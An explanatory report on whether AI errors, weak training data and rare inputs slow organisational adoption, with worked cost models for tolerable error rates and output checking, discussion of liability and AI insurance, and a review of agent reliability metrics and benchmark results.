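# Unreliable outputs, poor data and rare inputs as obstacles to the adoption of AI

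## The claim that errors hold back the use of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as reading documents, forecasting demand or steering a car, usually by applying patterns learned from large amounts of data. Organisations often start using AI long after it becomes able to do the work, and some never start. Many researchers and managers attribute part of this delay to errors made by AI systems. They argue that organisations cannot rely on the outputs, that many specific uses lack good training data, and that systems fail on rare inputs.

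In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known version of the claim. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI can do and what people can count on it to do, and call it a major barrier to useful AI agents. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that errors by AI systems "can decrease willingness to deploy them in high-stakes contexts". The public seems to share the concern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. But people complain about tools they use every day, so a common concern doesn't show that adoption has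 slowed. In *New Paper*, an essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan more cautiously suggest unreliability as one possible reason why the economic effects of agents have been gradual, and they call their findings tentative.

### Trial, deployment and adoption

An insurer that wants software to handle home insurance claims might first run it on last year's claims, which its staff have already settled. This is a trial, because a wrong answer harms nobody. The insurer might next let the system settle live claims in one region. This is a deployment, because customers are now paid or refused based on the output. The claims department adopts the system when it uses it as a regular part of its work, and the firm adopts it when the other departments and regions do the same. Errors can hold up any of these steps. A bad trial ends the project at little expense, while a bad deployment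 angers customers and may lead to a lawsuit.

Published figures do not always follow these distinctions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of the developers of 86 systems. It calls all of these systems "deployed", but of the 20 interview cases, 14 were in full production and 6 were pilots with real users. *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, sorts organisations into those that are experimenting, piloting or at least scaling. Narayanan and Kapoor use "adoption" for the decision to use a technology and "diffusion" for its wider spread through society. Adoption can involve very little use. They cite a study in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

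### Four kinds of system

A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns a label, a score or a forecast. An insurer might train one on its past claims to estimate how likely a new claim is to be fraudulent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report on about 50 uses of such predictions to make decisions about individuals, including predicting insurance risk. Most use decades-old statistical methods and a small set of variables that people picked by hand.

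A general language model is trained on a vast amount of text and responds to requests in ordinary language. The firm that uses it does not need to train it. The model could summarise a claim file for a member of staff, who then decides the claim. An agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It could look up the policy, write to the customer for a missing invoice and issue the payment. Other AI controls machines. The software in a driverless car uses sensor data to steer and brake, and nobody has time to review each output before it takes effect.

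In all four cases the organisation deploys the model as part of a larger system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. No single component appears to have failed, and tests of the model alone would miss the problem.

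### Three obstacles in one claims department

Suppose the insurer's system receives the same burst-pipe claim twice, with the same photographs and policy, and approves it on Monday but refuses it on Thursday. This is a failure of reliability, the degree to which a system behaves consistently, signals when it may be wrong and keeps its failures small. Language models are prone to such variation, partly because they normally choose each word partly at random.

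Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, does not show whether its errors are predictable. Suppose two systems each settle 950 of 1,000 insurance claims correctly. One errs on exactly the 50 claims that include a handwritten invoice, so the insurer can send those to its staff and leave the rest to the software. The other errs on 50 claims scattered at random, with nothing to mark them, so the insurer must either accept the mistakes or re-examine all 1,000 claims, with higher staffing costs. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents, arguing that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random. They add that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust.

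Suppose instead that the system returns the same wrong answer every time. For years the insurer's clerks entered "refused" whenever a customer withdrew a claim, because the form had no other code. A model trained on those records will refuse similar claims from customers who are entitled to payment. This is a problem of data quality, meaning whether the data is correct, complete, representative and current enough for its use. Running the claim again won't reveal the error. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal it either, because the insurer would probably draw its test cases from the same records, and the model would score well by reproducing the clerks' mistake. Somebody has to reopen the old files and judge them again, which is slow and expensive.

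Then the insurer receives a claim for damage from a leaking home battery, a product that hardly existed when it collected its records. The records are accurate and the system is consistent on claims like those in the records, but this claim is unlike any of them. It is a rare input, a case unlike nearly all those on which the system was trained or tested. The output may look as confident as any other. Such cases have little effect on average accuracy. If one claim in 10,000 is of this sort and the system fails on every one, its accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, even if the claim is for a whole house. If home batteries became common, the insurer would face a different problem, a change in the whole mix of claims, which researchers call distribution shift.

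The obstacles also cause one another. Pan, Hong and Xie list missing values, wrong labels and shifts in the data among the causes of failures in AI systems. Inconsistent data can make outputs unreliable. If the insurer's clerks settled near-identical claims in opposite ways, the model has no firm basis for either answer, and a small change in the customer's wording can change the output. Gaps in the data can make common inputs rare for the system. If an insurer trained its system only on houses, every claim from a flat is a rare input for it, even if many people live in flats. And if the insurer trains the next version on the system's own decisions, random errors in those decisions become errors in the training data.

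The same failure can count as both "inaccurate results" and "poor data", which is a difficulty for any survey that offers them as separate answers. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the variables used to train it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that variable was itself a consequence of the condition the tool had to predict. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A doctor would have described the problem as unreliable output and an engineer would have described it as a data fault, and both would have been right.

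### The claim in five premises

Errors alone do not slow anything down. To get from errors to a slower spread of AI, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems fail at some rate and in some pattern.
2. Many uses tolerate fewer failures than that, or need to know the pattern in advance.
3. Closing the gap, by checking outputs, improving data or narrowing the task, costs money and time.
4. These costs stop or delay deployments.
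5. The delays add up to a significant slowdown: a delay in adoption, against a stated baseline, that is large enough to matter and that has errors as its traceable cause.

Researchers gather evidence on premise 1 by running a system on many cases with known answers, repeating the runs and varying the conditions. Records from live use also help if they include successes as well as failures. Pan, Hong and Xie hold that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. News stories rarely meet this standard. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, which shows that such failures happen but not how often. Test results also go out of date, because they may no longer hold after the system's owner changes the model, the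 data or the tools.

The evidence for premise 2 lies mostly outside the AI system: the consequences of a wrong decision, how often people make the same mistake, who would catch it, and what the law requires. A statement that AI is "not reliable enough" therefore needs to specify the use. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name, which is annoying, with an agent that runs an industrial plant erratically, which is unacceptable. They say that tools get a reliability "discount" when a person reviews the output, meaning that they can be less reliable. The insurer could therefore use a language model to draft letters for its staff long before it would let the same model refuse claims unsupervised.

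Premise 3 depends on how budgets and working hours are spent, and the evidence on this is fairly direct. Among the systems that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed, 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the outputs, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One of the teams they interviewed builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, which is similar to the invented example. In a fixed sequence, the agent looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. A language model scores confidence in each response, and human experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The team spent months collecting and labelling data, but it still learns of some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late.

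Better AI does not automatically reduce the cost of checking its work. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a theoretical model of firms in which capability determines which tasks a firm gives to AI, and reliability determines how much checking and rework each of those tasks needs. A more capable system with the same error rate can therefore raise the total cost of checking, because more work passes through it. Whether the firm still benefits depends on how much it saves on each task.

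Premise 4 is harder to test, since a project that never started leaves few records. The developers in the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues named reliability as their top challenge, yet every system in the main analysis was already in production or in a pilot. The teams had reached that stage by restricting what the agents could do, for instance by letting them read data but not change it. This is good evidence that errors create extra work and limit the scope of a deployment. The analysis left out systems that had not reached users, so it cannot show how many deployments errors prevented. Better evidence would come from abandoned projects, from the reasons firms give for holding back, and from comparisons between uses that differ mainly in how serious an error would be.

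Supporting premise 5 requires adoption figures over time, a baseline for comparison, and some way to separate errors from other causes. Slow adoption alone proves little. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric dynamos did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around electric power. This account explains the delay by the need to change the factories, without assuming that the dynamos were faulty.

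### Rival explanations

Organisations may also avoid AI because they lack the skills, find the law unclear, fear for private data, find the cost too high or see no use for it. Euronews (2026), citing Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reports that missing expertise, privacy concerns and legal uncertainty are the main barriers among European businesses. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) lists factors identified in earlier research, including data quality and reliability as well as cost, regulation, trust and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems. Kapoor himself now emphasises a different factor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in what AI can do.

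These explanations can all apply to the same firm, but the total delay is then not necessarily the sum of the separate delays. Suppose the insurer's lawyers need twelve months to approve automated decisions, its engineers need eight months to reduce errors, and both start on the same day. Even a system with no errors would have taken twelve months to go live. But if the lawyers take that long because they worry about wrongful refusals, errors also cause the legal delay. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) finds little evidence in earlier studies on how such barriers interact when a firm cannot move an experimental agent into production.

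## How large an error rate a use can bear

The second of the five premises holds that many uses tolerate fewer failures than AI systems produce. A comparison of costs turns this into a number. Suppose one of the insurer's staff does a task for w dollars and gets it wrong at rate q. An AI system does the same task for a dollars and gets it wrong at rate p. Each error costs the insurer L dollars, which covers the money paid out by mistake, the complaint, the hours of correction and perhaps a lawsuit. On average the person then costs w + qL per case, and the AI costs a + pL if nobody checks its work. The AI is cheaper as long as

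a + pL < w + qL, or p < q + (w − a)/L.

The right-hand side is the tolerable error rate, the highest error rate at which using the system still costs less than the alternative. It equals the error rate of the insurer's own staff plus the increase in that rate that the saving on labour would pay for.

Suppose a person costs $20 per case and errs in 2% of cases, while the AI costs $0.50 per case. If an error costs $100, perhaps because a letter goes to the wrong department, the AI saves money as long as it errs in fewer than 21.5% of cases, so it could make ten times as many mistakes as the person and still be worth using. If an error costs $10,000, perhaps because a wrongly refused claim ends in a legal dispute, the limit falls to about 2.2%. A system that errs in 5% of cases would therefore save money on the first task but cost more than the person on the second.

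At $1 million per error, the limit is 2.002%. As errors become more expensive, the tolerable error rate falls towards the person's own rate, but not below it. A manager who wants AI never to fail at such work is asking for more than the staff deliver, though there can be good reasons to do so. Customers and regulators may forgive a machine less readily than a clerk, and one fault in a system can spoil thousands of cases before anyone notices. If an error by the AI costs $20,000 and the same error by a person costs $10,000, the limit falls to 1.1%, about half the person's rate.

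The AI's cost per case also has to include a share of the set-up cost. If the insurer spends $195,000 on preparing data and testing, and the system processes 10,000 claims, set-up adds $19.50 to each claim, which cancels the whole saving. Over a million claims, the same set-up cost adds less than 20 cents to each.

### Paying for a check

An organisation can use a system whose error rate is above the limit if somebody checks the outputs. Let a check cost c per case and catch a share s of the errors, and let a person redo each case in which the check finds an error. The average cost per case becomes

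a + c + psw + p(1 − s)L.

The third term is the cost of redoing the cases caught, and the last is the loss from missed errors. With an AI error rate of 5% and a loss of $10,000 per error, a case costs $220 when the person does it and $500.50 when the AI does it unchecked. If a check costs $8 and catches 90% of errors, a case done by the checked AI costs $59.40, of which $50 comes from missed errors. If the check costs $18 and catches only 60%, the total is $219.10, just 90 cents less than for the person. Checking then costs nearly as much as doing the task, and 2% of cases still go out wrong, the same share as when the person did them.

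The quality of the check therefore matters as much as that of the AI. The insurer could tolerate an AI error rate of almost 21% with the $8 check, but only 5% with the $18 check.

A check is worth buying only if it costs less than ps(L − w), the loss it prevents minus the cost of the rework. For the 90% check, this comes to $449 per case when an error costs $10,000 and $3.60 when an error costs $100, so an $8 check is worth buying only at the higher error cost. At a 5% error rate, it becomes worthwhile for the insurer once an error costs more than about $198.

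These sums understate the cost of the checked AI because they leave out mistakes by the person who redoes cases and correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. If the person redoing cases errs at the usual 2% rate, the total with the $18 check rises to $225.10, more than the cost of using the person alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people give too much weight to information that they and the AI share, and in which a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person involved.

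A larger problem is that the comparison is with a person whose work nobody checks. An insurer that loses $10,000 per mistake probably already has a second member of staff review important decisions. If the $8 check works equally well on the person's cases, the checked person costs $48.36, which is less than the checked AI. For the AI to cost less than the checked person, its error rate has to fall below about 3.9%.

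### Which uses should come first

On this reasoning, organisations should automate first where errors cost little, checking is much quicker than doing the work, the work is expensive, the set-up cost is spread over many similar cases, and people also make many mistakes. For example, if each error costs $10,000, the acceptable error rate for unchecked AI rises from 2.2% to 4% when a task costs $200 instead of $20. A professional's report can therefore be a better candidate for automation than a clerk's form, even if the AI makes more mistakes in the report.

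How much easier it is to check work than to do it varies widely. A programmer can run a short piece of code and see at once whether it works, but somebody checking the translation of a contract has to read both versions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) attributes the pattern of early adoption to ease of checking, because the first widely used systems produced chat, images and short bursts of code that people could check in seconds. Other explanations also fit, since chat and images were cheap to try and most mistakes in them did little harm.

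The formula also predicts that steady progress in AI will have uneven effects. Cutting an error rate from 20% to 10% doesn't make unchecked use worthwhile on the $10,000 task, because both rates are far above the limit. A later fall from 2.3% to 2.1% makes unchecked AI the cheaper option for every such task at once.

### Sudden switches

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find similar jumps in a model of a single worker. The worker decides how often to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each further bit of effort catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. For any given level of checking, the worker's gain or loss from delegation is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate all of them or none. A small change in the worker's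 skill or in the AI can therefore move the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, with or without checks.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. If the worker cannot spot the AI's errors at all and the task takes 1.3 units of effort, the worker does better by continuing to do it. At 1.5 units, the worker does better by giving every task to the less accurate AI. The institution then gets 4.9 units of value per task, instead of about 7 from the worker's own effort.

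The worker in this example behaves this way because the institution loses more from a failure than the worker does, not because the worker is lazy or mistaken. Huang and colleagues conclude that access to AI can raise the value of workers who are good at checking and lower the value of those who are not. Their result concerns one worker and one kind of task. Thresholds differ between tasks, workers and firms, so many sudden switches can add up to a gradual rise in use across an economy.

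### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues apply the same two costs to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on the checker's wage and experience, and on how long it takes to learn whether the result was right. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Somebody remains responsible for the outcome during those years, and Catalini and colleagues count that as part of the cost of checking.

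Automation is cheap in the model if it costs less than a person's wage. Checking is affordable if it costs less than the organisation is willing to spend on it. The two conditions give four zones of work:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation is cheap** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Automation is expensive** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

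More computing power moves tasks from the lower row to the upper one. Catalini and colleagues see no equally strong force that moves tasks from the right-hand column to the left. They expect some tasks to move from left to right, because people learn to check work by doing it first, and AI takes over the junior jobs where they used to learn. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experienced checkers work faster, but their wages may rise enough to outweigh the savings from their speed.

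The name "Runaway Risk Zone" fits only tasks where errors are expensive. On the $100 task, with an AI that errs in 5% of cases, the insurer would pay at most $3.60 for a check that costs $8, which puts the task in the zone. But the errors cost only $5 per case, and the unchecked AI saves far more than that. In the model, unverified AI work also adds nothing to useful output, which is much too harsh an assumption for work that is right 95% of the time and does little damage otherwise.

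Checking may also become cheaper. Catalini and colleagues themselves list ways to reduce its cost, including tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, tamper-proof records of what the agent did, and simulated practice for new checkers. They are sceptical about using one AI to check another, because two similar systems may share the same blind spots. If they do, the checker in the formula would have a low price and a low s, and the insurer might not know that s was low.

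### One weak step

The tasks so far have stood alone, but most work consists of several steps. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production is named after the type of rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. As The Scaffold's *the work that remains* recounts, output in Kremer's theory equals the product of the qualities of the steps rather than their sum. If a process needs all ten of its steps to succeed and each does so 99% of the time, the process succeeds about 90% of the time. If one step always fails, the process produces nothing of value, however reliable the other nine are.

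An error in a step that costs $20 may spoil a product worth $10,000, so the insurer has to use the larger figure for L. The expected loss also depends on how reliable the other steps are. Suppose AI takes over one of ten steps and lowers that step's success rate by four percentage points. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the expected loss is about $365 per product. If they each succeed 90% of the time, it is about $155, because many of the products would have failed anyway. The organisations with the best people and procedures therefore lose the most from an unreliable step and have the most reason to wait before adopting AI.

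Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add an effect that favours AI. When a machine takes over one step, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one step therefore changes the return from automating the rest, and a firm may do best to automate several steps together or none at all, even while the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that in a sequence of steps, a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if AI also does the steps next to it. In their data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. They also find that improvements in AI quality can bring small returns at some stages and larger ones later.

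Jones and Tonetti calculate that such weak links make growth speed up very slowly across a whole economy, because output still depends on the tasks people do even after machines have taken over most others. Marginal Revolution's *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* (2024) raises the possibility that people are the weak link, lowering the reliability of a process in which the AI performs better than they do.

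O-ring reasoning, which multiplies the success rates of the steps, applies less well when later steps can catch errors. A faulty seal in a rocket cannot be replaced in flight, but a payments clerk in an insurance office may notice that the previous step produced an absurd figure and send the claim back. Such a process tolerates errors much better than the product of success rates suggests.

### Who pays for an error

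The insurer can estimate its wages and error rates from its own records. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, because it depends partly on court rulings, contract terms and other insurers' decisions.

One of the best-known rulings concerns Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot had said that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.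 The member also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling made the airline pay in that dispute, but the sum is small. If every wrong answer cost the airline C$812.02 and the other figures were the same as the insurer's, in Canadian dollars, the tolerable error rate would be 4.4%. If only one misled customer in a hundred pursued a claim, the average cost of a wrong answer would fall to about C$8, and even a chatbot that was always wrong would cost the airline less than its staff do. These estimates leave out lost customers, bad publicity and the hours spent on the dispute, which may well matter more to an airline than the damages. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal's decision is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable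 for their AI tools.

A firm can also try to pass the loss to its supplier by contract. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that this is easier for some kinds of work than others. A firm can hand over the work of extracting data from documents, because it can check the result cheaply and the supplier can accept responsibility for it. An auditor's signature is different because its value lies in the auditor's responsibility for the accounts. Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to keep control of such functions, and of the evidence and reviews behind them, even when an outside agent does much of the preparation. They illustrate their theory with examples but have not tested it on a sample of firms.

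Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular premium. Many ordinary liability policies may already cover damage caused by AI because they do not mention it. But according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), more American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use three standard clauses that exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It extends to a policyholder's failure to recognise AI content produced by others. In July 2026 nobody yet knew how many insurers would apply such clauses at renewal.

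Other insurers explicitly cover AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists performance warranties from Munich Re, a 2025 policy from Armilla that requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, and a January 2026 policy from Testudo that focuses on the risk of lawsuits. McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the British firm CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their policies, while American ones remain focused on exclusions.

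When an insurer excludes AI errors from a policy, the harm from an error stays the same, but the firm that deployed the system has to pay for it, which lowers the error rate the firm can tolerate. The effect of new cover for these errors depends on its terms. If the premium is the same whatever the error rate, the firm has less reason to pay for checks. If the insurer tests the model first and charges more for a worse one, the firm has a reason to reduce errors before anyone suffers a loss.

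There is little sign so far that a lack of insurance has stopped firms from using AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh as saying there has been "very limited claim activity to date". Lawsuits are multiplying, but a lawyer told Insurance Journal that most concern issues such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. Many of those lawsuits would arise even if the AI's outputs were accurate. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario, from a report by AIUC, in which insurers withdraw cover, businesses cut back on AI and the economic costs reach trillions of dollars. AIUC has a commercial interest in specialist AI insurance.

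Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. When a thousand clerks make unrelated mistakes, an insurer can predict the total loss fairly well. But a fault in a model that a thousand firms use may produce a thousand claims in the same week. Even if the average loss per case is the same, the insurer has to hold more money in reserve for the model and will charge for it.

### When firms deploy without checking

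Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will adopt AI even where errors and checks are costly, which is nearly the opposite of what the report has suggested so far. They write that the difficulty of checking "does not stop deployment", because automation saves money at once and a firm that holds back loses business to competitors that automate. The harm from an unchecked error may come years later, and much of it may fall on customers or the public. Firms therefore deploy AI without the checks. Errors then cause hidden harm, while adoption continues at the same pace or speeds up.

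In the model, a firm spends more on checking when it must pay for more of the harm and when it runs more agents. If it pays for none of the harm, its spending on checks falls to the minimum. Competition further weakens the incentive to check. A firm that develops better checks also helps its rivals, who learn from its methods and from the failures it finds, so every firm has a reason to leave that work to others. Buyers cannot easily tell checked from unchecked output, so careful suppliers lose sales to cheaper ones.

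The insurer can have a strong incentive to leave the AI unchecked. Suppose a wrongly refused claim does $10,000 of damage but the insurer bears only 1% of it, or $100, because most customers give up. Its staff cost $22 per claim and the unchecked AI costs $5.50, so the insurer saves $16.50 per claim, while customers and others lose an extra $297 on average. The $8 check would prevent most of that loss, but it would cost the insurer more than it saved.

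A firm can reach the same position by mistake even if it bears the whole loss. If the insurer believes its system errs in 1% of cases but it actually errs in 5%, the insurer expects the unchecked AI to cost $100.50 per claim and switches to it. The real cost is $500.50, compared with $220 for the person, and the insurer may not find out until the disputes reach court. In Huang and colleagues' model, a firm can also reach this position when managers require checks but workers gain too little from doing them.

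This argument still rests on little evidence about what firms do. Catalini and colleagues rely mainly on theory and on historical parallels, such as the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis and the drug thalidomide, which chemists could make before anyone understood its long-term effects. The survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found heavy use of human evaluators, which suggests that many firms do pay people to check AI outputs. But such a survey would miss employees who use AI without telling their managers, a practice that Catalini and colleagues cite as support for their argument.

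Whether errors lead to delay or to hidden harm depends on who bears the loss, whether they know about it in time, and how good the available check is. The following cases all assume an AI that errs 5% of the time and an insurer that knows this:

| Damage per error | Share the insurer bears | Available check | Insurer's cheapest choice | Cost to the insurer | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
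| $100 | All | $8, catches 90% | AI without checks | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| $10,000 | All | $8, catches 90% | AI with checks | $59.40 | $59.40 |
| $10,000 | All | $18, catches 50% | Person | $220 | $220 |
| $10,000 | 1% | $8, catches 90% | AI without checks | $5.50 | $500.50 |

Adoption is delayed only in the third case, until either the AI's error rate falls to about 4% and the poor check becomes worthwhile, or somebody invents a better check. In the second case the insurer adopts AI but gives up part of the saving. The first and fourth cases look identical in the insurer's accounts and in any survey of AI use, although the fourth does great damage. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare or harmless.

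The fourth case can also turn into the third. If misled customers begin to sue, or regulators fine the insurer, its share of the damage rises. At a 5% error rate, the unchecked AI costs the insurer more than the person does once that share exceeds $650 per error. An insurer without a good check would then have to withdraw its system, and other insurers that had seen the lawsuits might postpone adopting one.

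## Reliability and how it is measured

The insurer's cost formulas use a single number, p, for how often the AI errs. They therefore don't distinguish a system that errs only on claims with handwritten invoices from one that errs equally often but at random, although the insurer can work around only the predictable errors. The insurer can tell such systems apart by running each task several times. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time, but the first always fails the same tenth of tasks, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task. Over five runs of every task, the first agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and the second on about 59% (0.9⁵).

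Two measures capture the difference. If r is an agent's success rate on a particular task, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − r)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of r^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
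| Fails at random | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The random agent scores higher on pass@5, and it is better for some users. A high pass@k is useful only to somebody who can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, such as a programmer with a good automatic test, who can let the agent try five times and keep the version that works. The insurer cannot send a customer five settlement letters and keep the right one, so it should look at pass^k.

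### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and found the same four concerns in each. A system should behave the same way under the same conditions (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), show when it is likely to fail (predictability) and keep the harm from its failures small (safety). The researchers turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The main ones are:

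| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average over tasks of 1 − v/[r(1 − r)], where r is the share of runs that succeed and v is the sample variance of the results |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−V), where V is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults, formats and rewording | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
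| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, across bands of confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
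| Safety | Overall | 1 − (share of tasks with a rule violation × average severity of the violations) |

Consistency also covers the steps an agent takes. An agent that handles orders might charge the customer's card before checking the stock on one run and after checking it on the next. Both runs may end well, but an interruption halfway through would leave different problems to fix, and an auditor would have two procedures to examine. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare both the mix and the order of actions across runs.

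The formula for outcomes divides by r(1 − r) so that the score reflects consistency rather than ability. With five pass-or-fail runs, the ratio v/[r(1 − r)] equals 1.25 whenever the results are mixed, whatever the split. As printed, the formula therefore gives the same score to a task the agent solves four times in five and one it solves two times in five. An agent that fails every task every time gets the highest score, so the score means little unless the reader also knows the agent's accuracy.

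Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that review computer code. The first reports 70% confidence in every review, while the second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second's confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Yet only the second agent's confidence discriminates between right and wrong reviews, so only it helps in deciding which reviews a person should repeat. The Brier score takes account of both properties, and the second agent does better on it, scoring 0.97 to the first agent's 0.79.

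The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that did the most serious kind of damage in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99 for safety.

### Results for 14 models

The researchers tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 26 verified tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed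 the names and formats that the tools used. They asked each agent to rate its confidence when it had finished, and used a language model to check for rule violations, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used on identical tasks varied widely. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, yet many did worse when the request was reworded. This is a problem for customer service agents, because customers word their requests differently.

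Newer models were better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. A firm could therefore find that a new model's confidence is about right on average but doesn't show which cases need a person. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

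Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, since failing the same hard tasks every time raises a weak model's score.

The finding of slow progress calls for some caution. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which make up two ninths of the overall score, so that part of the score could hardly rise. On τ-bench, a single task is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give different results. Where they could, they turned off the models' random choice of words to isolate other sources of variation, such as rounding differences on busy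 servers. Firms that leave it on may see less consistent behaviour than the researchers did.

Rabanser and colleagues later extended the study to 15 models for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference and reached the same conclusion. The 14 models in the February version were released before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so its scores do not measure how consistent these newer models are.

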